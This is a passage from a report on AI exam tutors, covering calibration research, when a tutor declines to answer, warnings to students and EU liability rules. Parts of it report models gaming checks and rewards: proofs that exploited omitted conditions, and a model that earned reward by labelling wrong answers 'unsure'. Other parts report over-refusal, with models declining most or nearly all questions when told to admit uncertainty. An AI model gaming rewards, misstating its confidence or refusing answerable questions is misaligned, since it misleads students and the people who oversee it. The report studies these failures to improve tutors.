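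A checker without an answer key is also limited by its own ability. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) describes research in which AI judges agreed with human experts mainly on questions that the judges could solve themselves. In *Have LLMs Advanced Enough?* (2023), the paper that introduced JEEBench, GPT-4 reviewed 80 of its own flawed solutions to JEE questions. It found no error in 46 and correctly fixed two.

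A calculator or algebra program takes little computation and is almost never wrong, but it checks only what the model gives it. It would confirm that t = 1 solves t² + 4t − 5 = 0, even though that is the wrong equation for the ball. Even Lean, a program that verifies every step of a mathematical proof, has this limit. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) used it to check a model's answers in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*. Two of the verified answers took advantage of the researchers accidentally leaving conditions out of the question, so the proofs were valid but didn't solve the intended problems.

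A verified answer key is the best check for the questions it covers, but it takes people time to make and can't help with new questions. Like a vote or a calculator, it would also miss the false gravity rule, which only a checker that reads the steps could catch.

### Why models guess

A model may also give an answer when there is good reason to doubt it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models guess for the same reason students do in exams without negative marking. Most tests of AI models give one point for a right answer and zero for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with probability *p* of being right scores *p* points on average by answering and zero by declining, so guessing raises its average score even when *p* is only 5%.

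Suppose two models can each answer 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly without guessing. If one guesses on the remaining 20 and the other declines to answer them, the model that guesses will score about 85 instead of 80, so a developer who chooses by score will choose it. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but could still rate "I don't know" below a reply containing false statements.

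They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. The average score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. JEE Main and NEET already work this way, with a threshold of 0.2. That suits an exam, but a tutor would need a much higher threshold.

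Training rewards can also encourage guessing. For example, PhysicsWallah's accuracy reward would give "I don't know" a zero, the same as a wrong answer.

Telling a trained model about the penalty for errors doesn't seem to undo the habit. When the JEEBench researchers gave GPT-4 the marking scheme and let it skip questions, its multiple-choice total fell from 308 to 198 out of 1,074. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that newer models' stated confidence stayed about as informative when the penalty rose, but the models didn't use it to decide when to decline to answer. These results fit the view that the habit comes from training, though neither experiment tested a model trained with a different scoring rule.

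Models lack some knowledge because it rarely appears in their training text. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the facts of some arbitrary kind, such as birthdays, appear only once in that text, a model trained only to predict text should get at least about 20% of facts of that kind wrong. They don't think guessing is inevitable, though. A system that used a database of answers and a calculator, and declined every other question, would never make anything up, but it would be a very limited tutor.

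### How later training changes confidence

Models trained only to predict text are often well calibrated. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's charts of GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions. The charts show that GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning, which rewards preferred or correct answers, and less well calibrated afterward.

The effect of later training depends on the method and on when someone measures confidence. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, trained one small model in three ways on the same set of mathematics problems:

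- **Supervised tuning** taught it to imitate a larger model's correct solutions.
- **Reinforcement learning** rewarded it for right final answers.
- **Distillation** had it write its own solutions while the larger model guided it token by token.

They measured confidence from the probabilities of the *k* most likely next tokens:

c = −(1/k) × Σ log p

This number is high when one token dominates. With two candidate tokens, probabilities of 0.98 and 0.01 give about 2.3, while 0.5 and 0.4 give about 0.8. The table shows how well confidence measured before any working predicted success, and how accurate two kinds of vote among finished solutions were. Its figures are averages over four sets of competition or textbook-style problems.

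| Training | AUROC before working | All solutions vote | Most confident 10% vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.59 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Supervised tuning | 0.53 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.32 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| Distillation | 0.64 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

After reinforcement learning, the model tended to be more confident at the start about problems it would fail. Its confidence became useful once it had committed to an approach, and filtering by confidence at that point raised accuracy by 5.4 points. After distillation, the model's early confidence was informative, but later in the working it was more confident in its wrong solutions than in its right ones. A company that retrains its tutor therefore can't assume that the tutor's old confidence signal still works.

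Li and colleagues studied only one model, with seven billion parameters, and only mathematics. Their results also concern ranking, so they don't show whether answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) examined calibration more directly in another small model. Supervised tuning produced well-calibrated confidence, while reinforcement learning and a related method pushed confidence towards extremes. A further round of supervised tuning could restore calibration.

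Developers can also reward calibration. *CALIBER* (2026) trains a model to state its confidence before and after working on a question. The first estimate should predict the share of the model's attempts at that question that succeed, and the second should predict whether this particular attempt is right. The model also gets a reward for correct answers.

### How well calibrated current models are

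The better models seem fairly well calibrated on calculations. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished questions, including 50 in mathematics. One task was to find the third decimal digit of the rounded product of √867 and √456. Nearly all the models did well on the mathematics questions, and their confidence was similarly high.

The main exception was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model of the kind a cheap tutor might use. Its Brier score over the whole test was 0.367, about twice the 0.1875 expected from guessing at random and stating 25% confidence. The best two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.103.

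Results were more mixed for proofs. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) asked models to fill gaps in proofs and found none well calibrated overall. When the models were most confident, their confidence differed from their accuracy by only 0.008 for GPT-5.2 and 0.05 for Claude Opus 4.5, but by 0.12 for Gemini 3.1.

GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra was very poorly calibrated on unsolved research problems. Khaitan and colleagues asked it to list geometry problems that it thought it had at least an even chance of solving. Its average estimate for the 87 suitable problems was 62%, but it solved only nine (10%), with an ECE of 0.513. It was better at ranking the problems by how likely it was to solve them, with an AUROC of 0.71. It solved three of the eight problems it rated between 80% and 89%, but only two of the 42 it rated below 60%. Selection may explain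 part of the overconfidence, since choosing problems with high estimates also tends to choose overestimates. The model also made these estimates before starting work, which is harder than judging a finished answer.

Psychologists have found a similar pattern in people, who are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Michael and colleagues tested for it in 11 models from 2025 or earlier by asking them to guess a person's age at death. When the guess had to be within a year, the models' stated confidence was 34%, but they had a 10% chance of being right. When it could be off by 20 years, their confidence was 81% and their chance of being right was 92%. Their confidence rose as the task got easier, but by less than their accuracy did. If exam tutors behave the same way, their confidence will be least reliable on the questions that students struggle with most.

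### Entrance exams and deployed tutors

Researchers have measured models' confidence on entrance-exam questions, but mostly with old models. Michael and colleagues found that the models they tested were underconfident on English questions from the SAT, an American college admissions test, and overconfident on logic questions from the LSAT, the law school equivalent. The JEEBench researchers tested GPT-4 on JEE Advanced multiple-choice questions, using the agreement among its solutions as a measure of confidence. Its confidence differed from its accuracy by about 0.10 on average, and it was slightly overconfident when most solutions agreed. GPT-4 did far too poorly on that test for this result to be much evidence about a tutor that gets 95% of questions right.

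The largest exam study, *Alvorada-Bench* (Godoy, 2025), asked 20 models to rate their confidence in their answers to 4,515 questions from Brazilian entrance exams. More than 90% of their most confident answers were correct, which Godoy calls well calibrated. But if that figure pools all 20 models, some of the apparent calibration could come from strong models being more confident than weak ones, even if no model was less confident in the answers it got wrong.

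Asking a model how hard a question is for students doesn't seem to be a good way to estimate whether the model will get it wrong. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, found that models' difficulty ratings for SAT and medical licensing questions barely predicted the models' own mistakes.

There seems to be no published calibration figure for a current model on JEE, NEET or gaokao questions. None of these studies measured a tutor that students were using, so their results may not carry over to one. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave four recent models the same inconclusive business data in two settings. At least 92% of replies were suitably cautious when the request was academic, but at most 18% were when it asked for practical advice. A student asking for help the night before a test might get the less cautious kind of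 reply.

A tutor's chance of being wrong may also depend on the language it answers in. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong 11% of the time in English and 18% of the time in Mandarin.

A coaching company could test its own tutor by recording the tutor's confidence in each answer and checking the answers against a key, but it would need many questions. A tutor with a 2% error rate makes only three or four mistakes on a 180-question NEET paper. To estimate that rate to within about one percentage point, the company would need roughly 800 answers in each confidence group.

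The company would also have to check by hand any of the tutor's answers that differed from the answer key, since mistakes in the key can make an accurate tutor look overconfident.

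## When a tutor should decline to answer, and how students take expressed doubt

When an AI tutor has low confidence in an answer, it can give the answer anyway, give it with a warning, or decline to answer, which researchers call abstention. The right choice depends on how much a wrong answer would hurt the student and on where else the student can get help.

### Choosing the cut-off

Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point to the student, a wrong answer costs *c* points, and no answer is worth zero. If the tutor's chance of being right is *p*, answering is worth on average

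p − c × (1 − p)

This is above zero only when

p > c / (1 + c)

If one wrong explanation cancels the benefit of nine right ones, *c* is 9, and the tutor should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, credits this idea to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow.

For a candidate in JEE Main or NEET, *c* is only 0.25, which gives a threshold of 20%. A tutor with the same threshold would sometimes give answers that had almost an 80% chance of being wrong. The candidate accepts such odds because a blank earns nothing and nobody in the exam hall can help, but a student whose tutor declines to answer can still ask someone else.

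That option changes the calculation. If declining is worth *d* points, because the student may find the answer elsewhere, the tutor should answer only when

p > (c + d) / (1 + c)

Suppose a teacher will explain the problem tomorrow morning, and that explanation is worth 90% as much as a right answer now. With *c* still at 0.25, the exam's own penalty, the threshold for answering rises from 20% to 92%. A student with no teacher has a lower *d*, which lowers the threshold. But that student is also less likely to have a false belief corrected, which raises *c* and therefore the threshold. It isn't obvious which effect is larger.

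Nobody seems to have measured *c* for exam candidates, but it is presumably higher for a mistake about a basic concept than for an arithmetic slip. A company could therefore set a higher threshold for explanations of concepts than for routine calculations.

### How many good answers a filter withholds

Coverage is the share of questions a system answers. Any filter that withholds wrong answers will also withhold some right ones, so it lowers coverage by more than it would if it withheld only wrong ones.

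If a tutor gives 1,000 answers and 50 are wrong, a filter that catches 80% of the errors and flags 10% of the right answers withholds 40 wrong answers and 95 right ones. Of the 865 answers the tutor still gives, 10 are wrong, so the error rate falls from 5% to about 1.2%. But about 70% of the 135 withheld answers were right.

The filter is worth having if the harm it prevents is greater than the help it withholds. Here, 40 × *c* must exceed 95, so *c* must be above about 2.4. The next table applies the same filter to tutors with different error rates, again for 1,000 questions.

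| Error rate before | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers withheld | Error rate after | Worth using if *c* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4 | 100 | 0.1% | 25 |
| 5% | 40 | 95 | 1.2% | 2.4 |
| 15% | 120 | 85 | 3.8% | 0.7 |

A filter that clearly helps a weak tutor can make a strong one worse. If *c* is 9, the tutor in the top row would be better off without this filter, because it withholds 25 right answers for each error it catches. To be worth using with that tutor, the filter would have to flag fewer than 3.6% of the right answers while still catching 80% of the errors.

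### Telling a model to decline

The easiest way to make a tutor abstain is to tell it to. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested several prompts for this, mainly on questions about obscure facts. Its own prompt asks the model to state its confidence, tells it that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and "I don't know" earns 0.4, and gives it five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. By the formula above, those points imply a confidence threshold of 70% for answering.

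The researchers also made the model give its best guess to every question it had declined. This let them check whether it had declined the right questions. These are the results for GPT-5 mini:

| Method | Questions answered | Error rate among answers | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 97% | 53% | 5% | 99% |
| "Say 'I don't know' when uncertain" | 29% | 22% | 88% | 47% |
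| I-CALM | 56% | 36% | 64% | 81% |
| Cut-off on stated confidence | 56% | 32% | 66% | 82% |

The plain instruction to admit uncertainty made GPT-5 mini withhold more than half of its right answers, and made Llama 3 8B, a small older model, decline 99.8% of the questions. I-CALM was much better balanced. Compared with ordinary software that withheld the answers in which the model stated the least confidence, I-CALM did slightly worse on GPT-5 mini but better on the other two models in the main test.

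If a tutor with a 5% error rate had a filter as good as I-CALM was for GPT-5 mini, it would decline about 214 of 1,000 questions and still be wrong on 2.3% of the rest. This filter is much worse than the one in the earlier example, which had rates of 80% and 10%. The comparison is rough, because GPT-5 mini was wrong on about half of the questions I-CALM was tested on, and exam tutors rarely do that badly.

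GPT-5 mini didn't seem to use the points to decide whether to answer. In a version without the five principles, raising the announced penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100 should have made the model answer only when it was more than 99% sure, but its error rate stayed at about 42%. When Zong and colleagues instead offered 40 points for declining, the best strategy was to decline every question. The model still answered many, and 28.5% of those answers were wrong.

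### Whether models follow a stated threshold

Kalai and colleagues, who proposed putting the threshold in the instructions, hoped for behavioural calibration, meaning that a model would decline the right questions at any threshold without having to state a percentage. The same model could then serve both a cautious coaching company and a relaxed quiz app.

Moon tested this on 12 versions of four small open models, using short factual questions. When the instructions set a threshold of 75%, the models declined 20% of the questions on average. They declined 91% after Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain". But with that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the share they declined by less than one percentage point, when it should have increased it.

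The models' behavior therefore depended on the wording, and the number had little effect. Poor estimates of their own accuracy don't fully explain this. In another test, Moon gave the models the probability that their own answer was right, so the task only required comparing two numbers, and the threshold still made very little difference. Larger open models, with up to 32 billion parameters, also declined about as often at a 90% threshold as at 50%.

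The strongest commercial models may do better. Moon notes that in a test by Kalai and colleagues, four of them declined more often as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four would have scored higher by declining every question.

Training can help, but the result may be fragile. Moon trained one small model to decline at two thresholds. At a third threshold, 75%, which it hadn't seen in training, the model answered only 1% of questions. When Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question, the model answered more than 93%. A student in a hurry could easily type something similar and accidentally get the tutor to answer questions it would otherwise decline.

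*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) gives more reason for optimism. It describes a training method that lets a model adjust its decisions to any confidence threshold the user gives. An earlier attempt by other researchers had failed. If this method works for exam questions, tutors would not need a separate filter. For now, a company that writes "answer only if you are 90% sure" into its tutor's instructions should check whether the tutor follows them.

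### Training a model to say it is unsure

*Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (An and Xu, 2025) takes a different approach by rewarding a model for expressing doubt at the right time. The model answered each training question ten times, adding "sure" or "unsure" each time, and software grouped the answers by meaning. The model earned a point for saying "sure" if at least five of the ten answers agreed, or for saying "unsure" if fewer did. It earned a separate reward for a right answer.

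The separate reward was essential. Without it, the model learned to earn points by giving scattered wrong answers and labeling each one "unsure", and it ended up declining to answer almost every question.

An and Xu tested two small models on four sets of questions, including science exam questions unlike those in the training data. Their main score combines how often a model still answers questions it used to get right with how often it declines those it used to get wrong. With their method, the two models scored 62 and 65 out of 100 on the science questions, compared with 57 and 61 with the next best method. But the share of all questions answered correctly fell from 65% to 52% for one model and from 69% to 58% for the other.

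The reward also can't correct a misconception, because when at least five of the ten answers share the same mistake, the model gets a higher reward for assigning it high confidence.

### Filtering answers outside the model

A company can get a model to abstain without training it to do so. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, trained three small models only to answer accurately. A separate program then estimated the chance that each answer was right and withheld the answer if that chance was below a cut-off. The best version of this program was a small classifier that read the model's internal activity.

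They compared this with three methods that train a model to decline, always at the same coverage (the share of questions answered), because the comparison would otherwise be misleading. A model that answers only 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right looks more reliable than one that answers 80% and gets 90% right, but the second might be just as accurate on the 5% of questions it is most confident about.

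When answering the same share of questions, the filtered models had error rates that were on average 1.5 percentage points lower than those of TruthRL, the strongest rival, and 8.1 and 9.4 points lower than those of two other methods. The advantage over TruthRL came from the one reasoning model tested, and TruthRL did slightly better on the other two models. The reasoning model's result is probably more relevant here, since most current tutors reason before answering.

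Zhang and colleagues also looked at why training models to abstain had seemed to work so well in earlier research. TruthRL and an untrained model with a good filter were about equally good at choosing which questions to decline. TruthRL made fewer errors because its training had also taught it to answer more questions correctly.

An outside filter is also easier to adjust, because the company can make the tutor more cautious the same day by changing one number. By contrast, when Zhang and colleagues retrained TruthRL with three different rewards for declining, its coverage changed by less than five percentage points in eight of nine cases.

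This approach would suit PhysicsWallah, which already trains its tutor for accuracy and has a large bank of questions for fitting a filter. The company would need to refit the filter after each round of training, because training often weakened the models' confidence signals in this study too.

### Setting a limit on errors

A company may prefer to start from an error rate it can accept. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, describe how to find the matching cut-off. The company runs its tutor on questions with known answers. For each possible cut-off, it counts the *n* answers that pass and the *w* of them that are wrong. It then calculates an upper limit for the true error rate, such as

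w/n + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

where *δ* is the chance the company will accept of the limit being too low. It chooses the cut-off that lets through the most answers while keeping this limit below the target.

The formula is very cautious when errors are rare. With a *δ* of 5% and a target of 2%, it would require 3,745 passing answers with no errors. Dong and Shinnou also use an exact calculation, which requires only 149, or 598 for a target of 0.5%. A coaching company could collect that many in each subject without much trouble, provided its answer key is right.

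Meeting a strict error target can require a model to decline many questions. On a set of trivia questions, Dong and Shinnou aimed for an error rate of at most 5%. Among seven small models, coverage (the share of questions answered) ranged from 24% to 72%, and for one model the method found no acceptable cut-off in 99 of 100 attempts. Qwen2.5-14B was wrong on about 9% of all the questions and had to decline 38% of them to lower its error rate to 4%.

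The guarantee applies only if students' questions resemble the ones the company used to set the cut-off. In Moon, a cut-off set and tested on the same mix of questions worked reasonably well, and the models answered fewer questions as the threshold rose. But a 75% cut-off set on one collection of trivia and applied to a harder one did worse than declining every question. A company therefore shouldn't reuse a cut-off set on last year's physics questions for this year's biology questions.

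Even a valid guarantee covers only the average error rate, so a tutor could stay under 2% overall with an error rate of 1% in mathematics and 5% in chemistry. The tests of all these methods also checked only final answers, mostly to short factual questions, which are more like NEET biology questions than JEE problems.

### What to do in place of answering

A tutor that declines to answer should offer the student some other help. A student who has 40 problems to finish and is told only "I don't know" will probably paste the question into a free chatbot, which may give the same wrong answer the tutor withheld, without checking it. The best kind of help depends on why the tutor is unsure.

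If the company has a verified solution, the tutor can show it. However, the tutor might pick the solution to a slightly different problem. A stored problem about a ball thrown from a 25-metre tower looks almost identical to one about a 20-metre tower, or one where the ball is thrown downward. Showing the stored question beside the student's own would let the student spot the difference. The tutor should still ask the student to try the problem before showing the solution.

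If a photo is unclear, the tutor can ask for another, or it can state what it has read, for example "a horizontal force of 20 newtons on a block on a slope", and ask whether that is right. The student can check this against the page without understanding the physics. A clearer photo won't help if the model can already read the question but gets the physics wrong.

The last option, passing the question to a teacher, is the safest but is slow and expensive. If a teacher earns ₹300 an hour and spends five minutes on each question, each one costs ₹25. If the tutor passes on 13.5% of questions, as in the earlier example, the average cost per question rises by about ₹3.40. That is roughly twice what a JEET AI subscriber who asks 30 questions a day pays for each one.

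A company would therefore want to try cheaper options first. It could send doubtful questions to a stronger model, which would cost far less than a teacher, and refer only those where the two models disagree to a teacher. That would miss questions where both models give the same wrong answer. It could also save teachers' time by sending them the tutor's draft answer with the student's attempt. In the example, 70% of those drafts would be right and need only approval, though a teacher who approves many drafts in a row may start to miss the wrong ones.

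There seems to be no published trial in which an AI tutor hands exam questions to a teacher. The nearest evidence, on whether chatbots follow such procedures at all, comes from *EduWild* (2026), which analyses 900 conversations between adult learners and chatbots that teachers had set up with their own instructions. The chatbots failed to follow the teacher's procedures and limits more often than they gave incorrect content.

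A written instruction to "send difficult questions to the teacher" may therefore not be enough. *EduWild* added a harness (control software around the model) to address the common failures, and these fell by 65% in a test with 200 people. This is weak evidence about handovers, because most of the improvement came from giving users less to deal with at once and the participants were acting out a scenario. But it fits Moon's results on thresholds. It is safer to put important rules in ordinary software than in the model's instructions.

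### When a warning is better than silence

A tutor can also give an answer and label it doubtful, as ChatGPT did with 12 of its mathematics answers on the Suneung. Whether this is better than declining depends on how the student responds to the label.

Suppose again that a wrong answer costs 9 points. Say that a warning makes students check, which cuts the cost of a wrong answer to 3 but also cuts the value of a right one to 0.7, because checking takes time. A labelled answer is then worth

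0.7p − 3 × (1 − p)

This is above zero when *p* is more than 81%, and it beats an unlabelled answer until *p* reaches about 95%. The tutor should answer plainly above 95%, add a warning between 81% and 95%, and decline below 81%. If students ignore the warning, the tutor should go back to a single cut-off at 90%.

The numbers are invented, but they show why experiments need to measure a warning's effect on both wrong and right answers. A warning helps students overall only if it reduces the harm from wrong answers by more than it reduces the help from right ones.

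### Trials of general warnings

Bo, Kumar and colleagues ran an early test in a Canadian university database course in spring 2024, described in *Disclosures & Disclaimers*. They had 199 students answer a question alone and then revise their answer with help from a GPT-4 tutor. For some students, the tutor ended each reply with a reminder to check its accuracy. The question had five options, any number of which could be right, much like the multiple-answer questions in JEE Advanced.

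The tutor was bad at this question, which the researchers hadn't intended. On average, students' marks fell by 0.10 out of 1 after using it, while their confidence in their answers rose by almost a full point on a seven-point scale. Marks fell by 0.05 for students who saw the reminders and by 0.14 for those who didn't.

That is a reduction of nearly two-thirds, about the same as the hypothetical cut from 9 points to 3. It narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.06), and it comes from a single question. Bo and colleagues also warn that the effect may wear off, which is a concern for exam candidates, who might see the same reminder thousands of times in a year.

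Students in that trial mostly didn't want to be responsible for checking the tutor's answers. They asked for answers they could trace to the textbook or lecture notes. Several also wanted to know how accurate the tutor was, and one suggested a percentage for each answer. This is another reason to show a verified solution where one exists, because the student can see its source.

A more recent trial tested warnings on younger pupils. In *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, Nagashima, Hladký and Rief studied 252 seventh-graders in Tokyo who were practising simultaneous equations with a cartoon fox tutor named Maddox. One group read that Maddox could make mistakes and that they should think critically about its guidance. The other read only that they should pay attention to its messages. Both groups had the same tutor, which gave fixed, correct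 hints.

Somewhat surprisingly, pupils who were warned about the tutor asked it for more hints than the others did (1.09 per step, compared with 0.75). Nagashima and colleagues suggest that the warned pupils may have wanted to clarify hints they doubted, or that the warning may have made them less sure of themselves. The two groups made mistakes at about the same rate and spent about the same time on each step.

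More hints could mean more careful checking or more dependence on the tutor. The trial can't show which, because it had no errors to catch and many pupils missed the final test when classes were cancelled.

### Constant doubt and shorter replies

Li and colleagues found that learners failed to report most of a statistics chatbot's planted errors. In a follow-up, they tested two possible remedies. One version of the chatbot always expressed uncertainty, and the other gave shorter replies.

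Learners adopted fewer wrong answers from the chatbot that always expressed doubt, but its effects on learning were mixed. Li and colleagues conclude that the doubt needs to be more credible, and that designers must keep learners working on the material even if they stop relying on the chatbot.

The mixed result makes sense, because expressing the same doubt about every answer doesn't help a student choose which ones to check. The tutor that gives every answer 88% confidence has the same problem. A student who responds by trusting everything less will reject some false explanations and some true ones. If the tutor is right 98% of the time, most of the rejected explanations would be true.

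Shorter replies helped learners detect logical errors, perhaps because a false step is easier to see in four lines than in twenty. Learners who got them didn't consult other resources more often. Brevity also doesn't help someone spot a wrong fact if they don't know the right one, which may be why *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* found no reliable benefit from length alone.

PhysicsWallah's training reward favours longer explanations, which has the opposite effect. A student is worse off with a long explanation that hides a false step than with a short one where the step is visible.

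### Saying how sure the tutor is

Doubt that varies from answer to answer should be more useful than the same warning on every answer. Research led by Mark Steyvers found that people generally overestimate how accurate language models are (UC Irvine, 2025). Explanations that convey the model's uncertainty can help people tell right answers from wrong ones. This works only if the model is less certain when it is more likely to be wrong, which is often not the case on hard questions.

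Word choice is a further problem because chatbots and people attach different probabilities to words like "maybe" and "probably", as Mayank Kejriwal explains in Fortune (2026). USC Viterbi's *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* (2026) reports that chatbots use "likely" for a probability of about 80%, while people take it to mean about 65%.

A student would therefore infer more doubt than the chatbot's wording was meant to convey. This may sometimes help by coincidence. If an overconfident model's "80%" answers are right only 65% of the time, a student who takes its wording to mean 65% has the correct impression. A developer who fixed the model's calibration without changing the words it uses to express confidence would then make students too doubtful.

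*An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) compared how people and older models such as GPT-4 and ERNIE-4 use words that express uncertainty. Current models may use these words differently. A tutor could avoid relying on them by giving a number from its own records, such as "about 7 in 10 of my answers to questions like this are right".

A warning would probably be most useful to a student deciding what to check if it named the doubtful step. If the tutor says "I'm not sure whether the ball was thrown up or down," the student can check the question in a few seconds, whereas a student told "This answer may contain errors" might have to check every line.

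## Rules in the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea

Suppose a 17-year-old is preparing for a competitive medical entrance exam with an AI tutor that her parents pay for and no school recommended. The tutor tells her, with no sign of doubt, that a gas always cools when it expands. She believes it, loses five marks in the exam and misses a place by three.

In all three jurisdictions, the supplier has probably not broken any AI-specific rules. The family might get some money back under consumer law, especially if the supplier promised accuracy, but compensation for her lost place is unlikely.

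| | Does an AI rule cover the wrong explanation? | Who could act | What the supplier may have to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | No, if the tutor only explains | Consumer authorities, courts | That the app matches its contract and advertising |
| United Kingdom | No, the standards cover products for schools in England | Consumer and advertising regulators, courts | Evidence for its advertising claims |
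| South Korea | No, only a duty to disclose the use of AI | Science ministry, competition regulator | That it told users about the AI, and evidence for its claims |

### Which education systems the EU treats as high-risk

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on systems that it classes as high-risk. It lists many of them in Annex III, which Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces as amended in July 2026. Point 3 of the list covers four uses of AI in education:

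- deciding who gets into an institution or course
- evaluating learning outcomes, including when the results steer a student's learning
- assessing what level of education someone will receive or can access
- detecting cheating during tests

The European Commission's guidance page *Education and vocational training* says that AI systems in this field may determine the course of a person's education and career. An AI tutor that explains thermodynamics doesn't make such decisions, but a bad enough explanation could still affect a student's career.

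The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) are much more detailed. They separate summative assessment, which leads to a grade or qualification, from formative assessment, which helps a student improve. Only summative assessment makes a system high-risk under the second item on the list. The table applies the draft to features that an AI tutor might have.

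| What the tutor does | High-risk under the draft? |
|---|---|
| Explains and corrects practice questions for a student who chose to use it | No |
| Adjusts the difficulty of exercises to the student's results | No |
| Writes progress reports that a teacher uses to decide grades | Yes |
| Recommends which course level a school should put a student in | Yes |
| Leads to an officially recognised certificate | Yes, unless an exception applies |

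A company could therefore make its tutor high-risk without changing any of the tutor's explanations. If a coaching school used the tutor's test results to sort students into beginner and advanced classes, the tutor would probably count as high-risk, because the Commission includes private and online institutions among those covered.

The Commission's draft may be narrower than the law. Annex III covers evaluation "when those outcomes are used to steer the learning process", which seems to describe a tutor that marks a practice test and chooses the next chapter. The draft lists personalised lessons as one use of such evaluations, but two paragraphs later it limits the high-risk class to summative assessment. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group, had already complained that the Act's high-risk rules left terms undefined and their scope uncertain. Its *AIAL Feedback to European Commission's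 AI Act High-Risk Targeted Consultation* (2025) concentrated on the education category.

The guidelines also still seem to be in draft. The Act gave the Commission until February 2, 2026 to issue them, but the draft came out only in May. According to the newsletter *Draft high-risk guidelines*, from EU AI Regulation Decoded, the draft is non-binding and the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026. Even a final version wouldn't bind the EU's Court of Justice, which could read the steering clause more broadly.

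### Accuracy duties that start in December 2027

The Act's accuracy duties apply only to high-risk systems and haven't started. Regulation 2026/1744, an amending law that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed them. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists education among the affected fields. The Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* that the new date for everything in Annex III is December 2, 2027. The original date was 16 months earlier.

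From then on, the supplier of a high-risk tutor will have to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy under Article 15, and state in the instructions for use what that level is and how it was measured. It will also have to manage risks, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. If a supplier breaches these duties, national authorities will be able to fine it up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower).

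Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no maximum error rate. A tutor that gets 3% of questions wrong could comply if the supplier disclosed the figure and could defend it as appropriate. A single false statement wouldn't by itself be a breach, even for a high-risk tutor. Suppliers of high-risk AI systems for education also carry out the required compliance assessment themselves, without an outside body.

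The Act's transparency duties cover more systems but require less. Since August 2, 2026, suppliers have had to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. This duty doesn't require suppliers to say how often the AI is wrong. Developers of general-purpose models must also document the models' capabilities and limits for companies that build on them. A coaching company could use this documentation to choose a better model, but its students have no right to see it.

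The Commission can add new uses to Annex III, but to add ordinary AI tutors it would have to show that they threaten health, safety or fundamental rights at least as seriously as the systems already listed. Some of the Act's criteria favour including tutors, such as how widely people use them and whether users are vulnerable because of their age. Another criterion is whether harm has already happened, and evidence of that is still lacking for exam candidates.

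### Compensation for a lost university place

The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, and courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. Member states must put the directive into national law by December 9, 2026, and it covers products placed on the market after that date.

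But the directive doesn't cover a lost university place. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised harm to mental health), damaged property, and destroyed or corrupted data. According to the recitals, which explain the directive's purpose, purely economic loss isn't enough to trigger liability. That would normally include the cost of another year of coaching or a lower salary later.

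A student who became clinically depressed after missing her place might fit one of the categories, but she would still have to show that a defect in the tutor caused the illness. She might also have to argue that the defect was in the software, because the recitals exclude information from the definition of a product. In a 2021 case under the older directive, the Court of Justice held that wrong advice didn't make an Austrian newspaper a defective product. The newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes, and one reader suffered a toxic reaction. No court seems to have decided whether a tutor's explanation is information, like the newspaper's advice, or part of how the software performs.

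Parents may get more help from their contract with the supplier. Under the EU's 2019 directive on digital content, an app must match its description and perform as well as a consumer can reasonably expect. If it doesn't, parents can ask the supplier to fix it and, failing that, seek a price reduction or end the contract. For a subscription, the supplier generally has to prove that the service met the standard. The supplier could probably prove this after a single mistake, since few people expect a tutor to be perfect. It would have more trouble if it had advertised "exam-accurate" chemistry and the app got a quarter of the questions wrong.

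The directive leaves damages to national law. In most countries the student would have to show that the explanation caused her wrong answer, and that the wrong answer lost her the place. She could perhaps show both if she saved the chat and the exam authority releases her answers, but few students will have these records.

### England's standards for AI in schools

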